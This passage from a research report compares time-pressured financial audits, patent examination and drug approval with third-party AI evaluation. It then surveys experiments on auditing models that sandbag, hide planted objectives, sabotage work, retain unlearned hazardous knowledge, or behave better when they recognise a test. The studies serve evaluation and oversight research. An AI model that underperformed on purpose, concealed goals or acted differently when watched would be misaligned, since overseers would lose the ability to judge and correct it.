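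Mocadlo tested a similar idea with 113 auditors, who had either 25 or 15 minutes to do two tasks in whichever order they liked. In the task with clear right answers, they checked five sales against shipping documents that contained three planted errors. The other task required more judgement. They estimated what a company might owe workers exposed to a hazardous chemical, and scored from 0 to 3 depending on how detailed their data was. A rough estimate from company-wide figures met the formal requirement and earned 1 point, while a careful estimate by country and size of claim earned 3.

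Of the 113 auditors, 67 began with the document check, which had clear answers. On average, they found about two of the three errors whether they had 25 minutes (2.00) or 15 (2.06). But their average score on the estimate, which needed judgement, fell from 1.94 with 25 minutes to 0.94 with 15.

This result needs some caution. The auditors who began with the estimate did worse on both tasks under pressure, and the predicted difference between the tasks wasn't significant across the whole sample (p = 0.38). The auditors also chose the order of the tasks themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An unfinished estimate scored 0, so some of those who left it until last may have run out of time.

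*Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* (Bowrin and King, 2010) reports a field experiment with 63 accountants. A shorter time limit made little difference on a simple task but reduced performance on a more complex one. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017), a review, describes a 2000 experiment by Asare, Trompeter and Wright. Auditors under pressure tested as many areas as before but did fewer and shallower tests in each, so a list of the areas tested would not show the change.

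### Whether auditors cut more where risk looks low

Cutting work would do less harm if auditors cut it only where errors were unlikely or unimportant. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts*, tested whether they do in a 2 × 2 × 2 experiment. They varied time budget pressure and the risk of a misstatement between groups, and asked every auditor about two shortcuts: testing only part of a sample and accepting doubtful evidence. Under pressure, auditors were more likely to cut the sample when the risk was low. Risk made no such difference to whether they accepted doubtful evidence.

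Auditors therefore take some shortcuts, but not all, mainly where they judge the risk to be low. The Big Four auditors also leaned towards agreeing that premature sign-off happens mainly in low-risk areas. This is sensible when the risk rating is right, but auditors who have underrated the risk in an area will do the least work where they are missing something.

Auditors don't always take more care with work rated high-risk, either. Mocadlo told some auditors that the chemical claims were high-risk, but they did no better on the estimate than the other auditors and were no more likely to start with it. This was a weak test, because only about half of the participants could later recall the risk ratings of both tasks.

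Auditors may also become more lenient when they feel responsible for the lack of time. Bennett (2012) varied both the deadline pressure and whether the auditor had caused it by testing late. In a later paper with Hatfield, which Pietsch and Messier summarise, auditors under high deadline pressure judged errors less serious only if they had caused the delay. They also tested fewer items when checking whether the client had fixed a problem.

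### Whether pressure makes auditors more efficient

Many psychologists expect performance to rise with mild pressure and fall with heavy pressure, forming an upside-down U. Mild pressure makes people concentrate, while heavy pressure makes them anxious and leads them to ignore useful information.

Some audit experiments fit the first half of this curve. Glover found in 1997 that auditors under time pressure were less influenced by irrelevant details, and so worked faster without becoming less effective. Choo found in 1995 that this benefit disappeared under higher pressure, when auditors began to ignore relevant details too. McDaniel argued that ordinary audits already take place near the top of the curve, in which case any extra pressure makes the work worse.

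The estimates that Margheim and colleagues collected for the senior auditor show why efficiency is a poor measure of whether there was enough time:

| Pressure on the senior auditor | Probability of being highly effective | Probability of being highly efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 87% | 62% |
| High deadline pressure only | 76% | 83% |
| High budget pressure only | 74% | 73% |
| Both high | 48% | 84% |

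Respondents expected the auditor under both pressures to work about as efficiently as one facing only a tight deadline, but to be effective much less often. If the two effects on effectiveness added up, the last figure in that column would be 63% instead of 48%. Statistical tests found no significant interaction, but with so few seniors in each group, the tests could easily have missed one.

In a 2011 experiment by Low and Tan, auditors did better on an inventory task when they knew while planning that they would be short of time, especially if they were told to design more efficient procedures. They improved by spending more of their time on the tests that worked, not by rushing. Low and Tan expected advance warning to help less on complex tasks if auditors lacked the expertise to redesign them.

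### What carries over to AI evaluators

None of these studies tested AI evaluators, so they apply to AI evaluation only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for deadline pressure. A developer usually plans its release date around its own business, and an evaluator who needs another week can't get it by working harder. Small teams can also face budget pressure if they have several models to test and too few staff.

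Staff at audited companies told Sweeney and Pierce in 2011 interviews that they could pressure auditors by setting earlier deadlines or delaying evidence, and that this influenced how many shortcuts the auditors took. AI developers have the same power over evaluators, because they decide when a checkpoint arrives and when the findings are due. METR's November 2025 log contains no evidence that OpenAI deliberately held back the final checkpoint, but an unintentional delay uses up as much time as a deliberate one.

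The financial link is weaker for some evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, whereas audit firms depend on their clients' fees. But METR still needs developers to invite it back, so it has some reason to finish on time and to avoid a dispute over a few missing days.

If evaluators behave like the auditors in Braun's and Mocadlo's experiments, they will finish running the standard tasks and do less elicitation and transcript reading. It is easy to check whether all 170 tasks ran. The other work is harder to judge, because an evaluator can try two prompts or two hundred, or skim a transcript instead of studying it, and still say the work was done. METR's log fits this pattern, with finished runs and an unfinished scaffold comparison. But one log is weak evidence, and finishing the main measurement first is also a reasonable choice.

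Evaluators may also run fewer tests when they expect little danger, for example because they believe that a model is a small step beyond the last one. This is reasonable, but it makes them less likely to discover that they are wrong. Mocadlo gives the example of WorldCom, a telecoms company that hid costs so that its ratio of costs to revenue stayed steady while the industry declined. Its auditors at Arthur Andersen found the steady ratio reassuring and didn't investigate. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake with a score that falls on the trend line, particularly if the model is underperforming on purpose.

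Premature sign-off applies less well to AI evaluations. Professional standards and firms' own programmes specify which steps financial auditors should complete, so an auditor who signs for a skipped step creates a false record. AI evaluators have no settled list of steps, so they can stop elicitation after two days without breaking a rule or lying to anyone. This probably makes falsification rarer, but it also makes incomplete work harder to see. Some evaluators, such as AISI, already write plans in advance, and publishing such plans would let readers compare them with the finished work.

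Software also records much of an AI evaluation. A reviewer with access to the logs can count the runs, token budgets and failed attempts, so it is hard to claim a test that never happened. Logs are less useful for showing whether someone thought carefully about a transcript. When time is short, evaluators can also easily skip the human check on an AI agent's first reading.

The biggest difference between AI evaluators and financial auditors is that AI evaluators can say what they left undone. A standard audit opinion doesn't list the tests the auditor would have run with another week, although audit rules cover cases where a client refuses access. When an evaluator discloses such limits, as METR did in November 2025, readers can allow for them. But disclosing a limit doesn't reveal the behaviours missed because of it, and evaluators can disclose only what they notice they skipped and are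 free to publish.

For these reasons, the percentages from the audit studies shouldn't be used to estimate how often AI evaluators take shortcuts. The studies are more useful for showing that pressure tends to reduce depth and judgement before it reduces the visible amount of work. Researchers could test the effect on AI evaluators directly by giving several teams the same model with the same hidden behaviour, randomly assigning them different amounts of time, and recording what they found and what work they dropped.

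The research on unreported hours is more immediately useful. If evaluators work nights and weekends to finish in ten business days, their report may be sound, but the developer will conclude that ten days are enough. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing their staff hours along with the length of the evaluation window.

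## Natural experiments with deadlines for auditors, examiners and inspectors

Natural experiments use decisions that reviewers made in their real work, so they don't depend on what auditors will admit in surveys or on the invented cases used in many of the experiments. A researcher finds a rule, promotion or schedule that changed how much time reviewers had, then compares their decisions with more time and with less. The comparison is sound only if nothing else that affects those decisions changed at the same time, and in most of these studies something else did.

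### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

The strongest evidence comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10–15%, so an examiner at the senior grade GS-14 has about half as long as one at the junior grade GS-7. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracks about 9,000 examiners across 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and closed by July 2012.

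Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't just get the easy ones. The study also compared examiners with their own earlier records, so any tendency to promote lenient examiners can't explain the result.

The table shows how much an examiner's grant rate rose after the examiner left GS-7. The hours are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. Simpler fields get fewer hours, but they shrink in about the same proportion from grade to grade.

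| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

These effects are large, given that the office granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner.

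The examiners also changed how they worked. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier publications and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness rejections take longer than other kinds, and they fell the most. They made up about 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and their share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which suggests they searched less.

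A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners reject too many applications. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by senior (GS-14) examiners than for those granted by junior (GS-7) examiners. The extra patents that senior examiners granted were therefore weaker than average, although a foreign rejection doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

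The most serious objection is that promotion also reduces supervision. Examiners gain partial authority to sign off their own decisions within GS-13 and full authority at GS-14, so grant rates may rise because they are slacking. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. After the jump at each promotion, rates drifted down while the examiner stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than 5 percentage points below where it had stood just after the promotion. For supervision to explain this pattern, supervisors would have to relax suddenly and then tighten up over several years. It is more likely that examiners slowly learn to work with fewer hours.

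### Drugs approved near a deadline

The evidence on drug reviews is much more contested. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to review nine in ten new drugs within six months for priority drugs and ten months for standard drugs (twelve until 1997). If the FDA misses its targets, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

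In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new black-box warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't replicate the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA deputy director also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

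Carpenter admitted that the paper had missed four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA's own records were also missing some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The ratio between the two rates had fallen from nearly five to three. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few classification errors could change the rates substantially. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%.

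*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), a later and larger analysis, first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four, and the approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. There was no such peak before the 1992 law. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month twelve to month ten when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

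In a comparison of safety records for 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is much less certain than it looks.

This comparison has a weakness that the patent study lacks, because drugs aren't randomly assigned to approval just before a deadline. If a drug's trial data are worrying, its review may run up to the deadline and the drug may cause more harm later, even if the deadline didn't affect the review. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but they couldn't adjust for doubts that reviewers never recorded.

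*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, an analysis of medicines for rare diseases, shows how this can mislead. Drugs given the faster priority review later had more serious safety events. But when the analysis included all the approval factors together, the significant predictors were long-term use and a boxed warning at approval.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2011 results with corrected data and extra variables, and found that the link between time constraints and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had written the agency's reply to the 2008 paper, so he wasn't neutral, but Carpenter was also defending his own work. The deadlines clearly changed the timing of approvals, but it remains unsettled whether they made the drugs less safe.

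*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), a newer study, avoids part of the problem by comparing approvals across calendar dates. It found that regulators in the US, Europe and Asia approve unusually many drugs in December and at the end of each month. December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US but not in other countries, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. None of these dates is an official deadline. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

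Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease. The excess was larger in years when regulators had left more approvals until December. US drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others, so companies probably weren't timing weaker applications to reach a busy office. The drugs approved in December also weren't more novel than others.

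Still, the outcome is a count of reports, and popular drugs generate more reports than rarely used ones. Adjusting for market size didn't remove the effect in the US, but the US estimate for December was only marginally significant in the most demanding comparison. The European estimate was stronger. I therefore think the calendar results moderately support the claim that rushed approvals are less safe, and the original deadline studies support it more weakly.

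### Shorter deadlines for audits and long days for inspectors

Two other studies cover work closer to an AI evaluator's, because the reviewer reports problems rather than licensing a product. The first looks at what happened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened the time that larger listed companies had to file their annual reports, from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the largest. In *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) found from companies' annual reports that earnings quality, meaning how well reported profits reflect the real state of the business, fell. They interpret this as a sign of worse audits. The effect was stronger among the smaller of the affected companies.

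The main difficulty is that the SEC's rules of 2003 and 2004 shortened the deadlines while also adding work for the same companies and their auditors, according to *Unexpected Consequences*. The companies' own accountants also had less time, so the accounts may have been worse before the auditors saw them.

Lambert and colleagues found that earnings quality fell only at companies where the rule reduced the number of days between the year-end and the audit report. If the extra work were the whole explanation, quality should also have fallen at companies that already filed early. This finding is only a partial answer, because companies that used to file late may have had weaker accounting departments, which would have struggled more with the new work.

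*Unexpected Consequences* reports that the new deadlines also hurt exempt companies whose auditor had many clients subject to the rules, because the auditor moved staff away from the exempt companies. A study that uses exempt companies as its comparison group could therefore underestimate the harm. AI evaluators could face the same staffing problem if two developers release models in the same fortnight, since a small team that rushes one report has fewer people for the other.

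In the second study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) compared food-safety inspections made at different points in an inspector's working day. They analysed thousands of inspections, including 5,328 that came first in the day and 3,618 that came second. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day. At that rate, the fourth visit would yield about 9% fewer citations than the first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past the end of their shift.

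The second figure is the better measure of time pressure, because the first could reflect tiredness alone. Neither figure comes from random assignment, so the kitchens that inspectors visit late in the day may differ from those they visit in the morning. Part of the variation in findings also has nothing to do with time, because inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance.

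### Whether reviewers find less or approve more

In the patent and food studies, reviewers with less time found fewer problems, and the audit results are consistent with this. Whether reviewers also approve more depends largely on the default outcome when they find no problems. US law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection has to grant it. Rejecting an application also takes longer than granting it, because a grant needs almost no justification. If applicants had to prove that their applications were valid, the same shortage of time might lead to delays or rejections instead.

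Drug companies do carry that burden, yet approvals surge before deadlines and holidays. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because politicians and the public judge regulators by how many drugs they approve, and because the harm from a bad drug may take years to appear. But they had no dates for rejections. Regulators may also have rejected more drugs in December, which would mean they were making more decisions overall rather than becoming more lenient.

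Haste can also do harm without changing the decision. A regulator might rightly approve a drug but set the dose too high or leave out a warning about a dangerous interaction. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees on a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines took effect. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Similarly, an AI evaluator could correctly report that a model is dangerous but test too few safeguards to say which ones work.

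These studies are much worse at detecting false positives. The drug studies cover only approved drugs, so they can't show whether rushed reviewers rejected good ones. The food studies count citations but have no independent record of how clean each kitchen was. This matters for AI evaluation, where a short window can cause false positives as well as false negatives.

### Whether more time keeps helping

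The patent data gives the best evidence of diminishing returns. On the AI schedule, an examiner loses 13.5 hours between GS-7 and GS-12, and the grant rate, adjusted for experience, rises by 0.36 percentage points for each hour lost. Between GS-12 and GS-14, the examiner loses another 8.2 hours, and the adjusted rate rises by 0.66 points per hour. Each hour therefore seems to matter more when the examiner has fewer.

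That conclusion depends on the adjustment. Without it, each lost hour raises the grant rate by about 0.85 points in both stretches, with no sign of diminishing returns. The examiners also gain signing authority in the second stretch, which could account for some of the steeper rise. With or without the adjustment, extra time still made a difference at the top of the range, where a GS-7 examiner had 45 hours. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports a later estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points. For junior examiners, that estimate relies on extrapolating well beyond the hours anyone in the data had.

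The audit deadlines seem to show the opposite. Lambert and colleagues found that the first cut did more harm than the second, even though auditors already had fewer days by the time of the second. Auditors may have adapted by then, much as patent examiners did in the years after a promotion. The second cut also applied to the largest companies, which have more staff to handle it. The new deadline may still have been too tight, since Farag (2017) concluded in *The impact of accelerated filing requirements on meeting audit report deadlines* that auditors of these companies appear to need more time.

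People adapt to deadlines, which is a reason not to judge one by its first year. Adaptation probably helps AI evaluators less than patent examiners, who handle the same kind of document for years. An evaluator's old tasks become too easy, and each new model may need different tools. Evaluators can adapt their contracts, software and reporting, but they will still have to repeat much of the elicitation for each new model.

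### Differences from AI evaluation

A third-party AI evaluator usually can't approve or block anything, so the rise in patent grants has no direct equivalent. The closest case is when a developer plans to release a model unless someone finds a serious problem. If the evaluator misses the problem, the developer releases the model, just as an examiner grants a patent after running out of time to find a reason to reject it.

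Unlike a patent examiner, an evaluator can report that the tests couldn't settle the question, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5. This prevents false reassurance only if the developer and the public understand that evidence is missing. A developer that treats "not enough time to tell" the same as "no danger found" is in effect presuming that the model is safe unless shown otherwise, as the patent office presumes that an applicant is entitled to a patent.

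The amounts of time also differ widely. Patent examiners lost about half their examination time over several promotions, while the SEC shortened a 90-day deadline by 15 days. Drug reviewers have months to work and access to a company's full trial results. None of these studies shows what happens when reviewers have ten business days to examine a new kind of system.

Researchers also could not easily repeat the patent study on AI evaluators, because there are far too few evaluations and the models differ too much from one another. A better design would compare each evaluation's findings at the deadline with its findings after more testing. An evaluator could lock its findings on the due date, keep testing the same version for another month after release, and publish what changed. Doing this for a dozen models would show how often the extra month altered a conclusion, as long as the developer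 kept the original version available and the evaluator kept the same level of access.

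## Experiments that vary how much of a model the auditor can see

The evidence on financial auditors, patent examiners and inspectors concerns time pressure. Research on AI models can also test the effect of access, because experimenters can plant a behaviour in a model, give auditors different tools and check their answers against what was planted. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and they support some kinds of deeper access much more strongly than others.

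### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors deeper access. At the time, the known outside audits of leading closed models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. The paper's main objection to black-box access is that a model has too many possible inputs to search, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, and one who can fine-tune the model can look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

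Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access helps auditors show that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. To show that it doesn't, black-box tests can only produce examples in which it doesn't pander. The auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to base the pandering on. They admit that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

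They argue separately for giving auditors non-public information ("outside-the-box access"), partly because it saves time. Developers often need weeks or months of testing to find good settings for fine-tuning a model, and an auditor who receives their code doesn't have to repeat that work.

The paper reviews earlier research. It shows that deeper access makes more techniques possible, but it doesn't compare auditors who had that access with auditors who didn't.

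Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected this argument in a 2024 post on the blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine*. She thinks an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and the engineers who fix the system should find the cause. In her view, an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. She argues that if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter. She also denies that black-box auditors have to guess at inputs, since they can use records of how the system treated real people.

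O'Neil is right about systems already in use whose harms show up in ordinary decisions. If a hospital's software gives Black patients less care than equally sick white patients, an auditor can find this in the records, and activations would add little. But Casper and colleagues have the better argument about unreleased frontier models, for which no such records exist. Evaluators of these models may also be looking for something very rare, or for knowledge hidden by the model's refusals. And O'Neil's point about passing tests holds only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which evaluators can no longer assume.

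The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the records O'Neil uses are non-public information that companies hand over or regulators demand. An evaluator with only API access has less information to work with.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests a way to decide how much access an audit needs. It treats black-box access as the minimum, because nobody can dispute that a system produced its own outputs, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Beyond that minimum, it recommends setting up the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states a claim, works out what evidence could overturn it, and asks for the access needed to get that evidence.

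### Recovering knowledge that a model seems to have lost

The best evidence for fine-tuning access comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took a small open model and applied eight methods of unlearning, or training meant to remove particular knowledge, here of hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would give about 25%.

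| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (the most successful unlearning method) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (the model often lost basic fluency) | 28% | 29% | 36% |
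| Average of all eight methods | 28% | 32% | 61% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, when most of it was still there. Black-box evaluators might have done even worse than the prompt attacks in the table, because two of the five attacks chose the prompt wording using gradients, which black-box evaluators can't compute.

The attacks probably recovered old knowledge instead of teaching the model something new, since they raised the original model's score by only one point. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Attacks on activations and weights needed less computation than the best prompt searches. An evaluator with ten business days could probably run a fine-tuning test if the developer had a working interface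 for it ready on the first day.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on 65 versions of the model, saved at different stages of unlearning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. AISI staff then tried a prompt attack that they had kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

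All 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models. Fine-tuning also risks false positives, because it can bring out knowledge that someone who can only send prompts to a closed model may never reach. The fine-tuned score is therefore best read as a cautious upper estimate for ordinary users, and as a realistic estimate for anyone who steals the weights or can fine-tune the model through an API. Evaluators can avoid confusion by publishing the scores from before and after fine-tuning.

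*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had earlier found a similar effect in models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the ability, even when the examples came from a narrower subject. When the researchers had no good examples but could grade the model's answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers and often worked too, but less reliably. An evaluator could lack good examples of the most advanced abilities, because nobody on the staff may be able to write one.

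### Catching deliberate underperformance

Fine-tuning was also the most useful tool for auditors trying to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team, working blind, tried to identify those two.

In the first stage, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three ordinary ones of sandbagging, because their harmless quirks looked suspicious in transcripts. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the probes also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough.

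In the second stage, the same auditors had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Their confidence that the model they had missed was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, and they cleared one of the ordinary models. But they also lost confidence in their verdict on the one model they had judged correctly in the first stage, so their final score was two out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

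Lack of time explains part of this poor result. For a team of four, 80 person-hours is half a working week. The auditors never fine-tuned one of the ordinary models they had wrongly flagged as sandbagging, or any model on the hacking test where the second sandbagging model was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that these two checks would probably have corrected both mistakes and raised the score to four out of five. The audit is the most direct evidence available that fine-tuning access loses much of its value when evaluators have too little time to use it, although the later analysis wasn't blind.

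The comparison between the stages doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the auditors also gained time and were already familiar with the models. There was also only one team of auditors. Still, the decisive evidence against the missed model came from fine-tuning it, and more hours without fine-tuning could not have produced that evidence.

Taylor and colleagues also found sandbagging easier to undo than to prove. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

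### Searching for a hidden objective

In these experiments, the auditors knew which ability or kind of behaviour to look for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a more open-ended problem in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to conceal this. Four teams then had a fixed number of days to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. The successful techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

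The teams had different members as well as different access. With only four teams, the result can't show how much of the difference in performance came from access and how much from skill. Repeating the game with the same teams wouldn't solve this, because a team can't play again once it has learned the answer.

Researchers can run an AI agent through an auditing game as often as they like, so they can keep the auditor the same and change only its tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tried this in July 2025 with the same hidden objective. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading activations and searching the training data were key to finding the objective. But Anthropic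 had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on a new problem.

Access to training data may matter less as tools for reading activations improve. Anthropic later built natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. According to its paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

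### Which tools help an auditing agent

Testing a tool on a single hidden objective gives little evidence of how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters. One version gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. All the models were trained not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and passed if any of its ten final guesses was right.

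| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

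The three best tools were all black-box. Their success came from a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without it, agents used the tools badly or ignored them, and did no better than with ordinary chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was particularly harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

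The experiment shows that well-built tools matter as much as the access itself, and evaluators can develop some of these tools in advance on open models. It doesn't show that white-box access is useless. Only the black-box tools had a helper to write varied prompts, while several of the white-box tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts. The agent's model was also small, and a stronger one might make better use of noisy evidence.

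The best tools also need more than an ordinary chat window. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts features such as generating the user's side of a conversation as black-box because they involve only text, but notes that they are not standard. A developer could offer these features without exposing the model's internals, but might want to limit them to trusted evaluators because they can draw out answers the model would normally avoid.

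People can spot some dangerous behaviour without special tools, provided they read the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

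The agent's own summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had marked individual transcripts correctly, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them. This supports the earlier concern that an evaluator who reads fewer transcripts may miss evidence the tests have already produced.

The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide, so the test was fairly easy. The auditor also worked at Anthropic and usually does this job in the company's real audits. Two of the three models showed egregious sabotage mainly in tasks that resembled Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that such models would be hard to identify without data from those settings. Without non-public information about how the developer uses its models, an outside evaluator might therefore test them in the wrong situations.

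### Models that recognise a test

The most recent case for white-box access focuses on evaluation awareness, which can make a model behave better in tests than in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer deal with this problem through black-box tests.

Its clearest evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. The model took covert actions, secretly breaking its instructions or hiding what it was doing, in 13.2% of tests. When the researchers deleted the parts of its reasoning that mentioned being in a test, the rate rose to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who accepted the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half, and more testing time would have made the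 figure more precise without correcting it.

This experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning. That goes beyond black-box access but falls well short of white-box access.

The argument for giving auditors access to activations depends on evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found spoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8% and, using tools that read the activations, unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

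It is hard to know how accurate these tools are, because nobody has an independent record of what a model has noticed. One reassuring sign is that their readings differ between tests and real use. In one Anthropic analysis, natural language autoencoders suggested awareness in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a rate below 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

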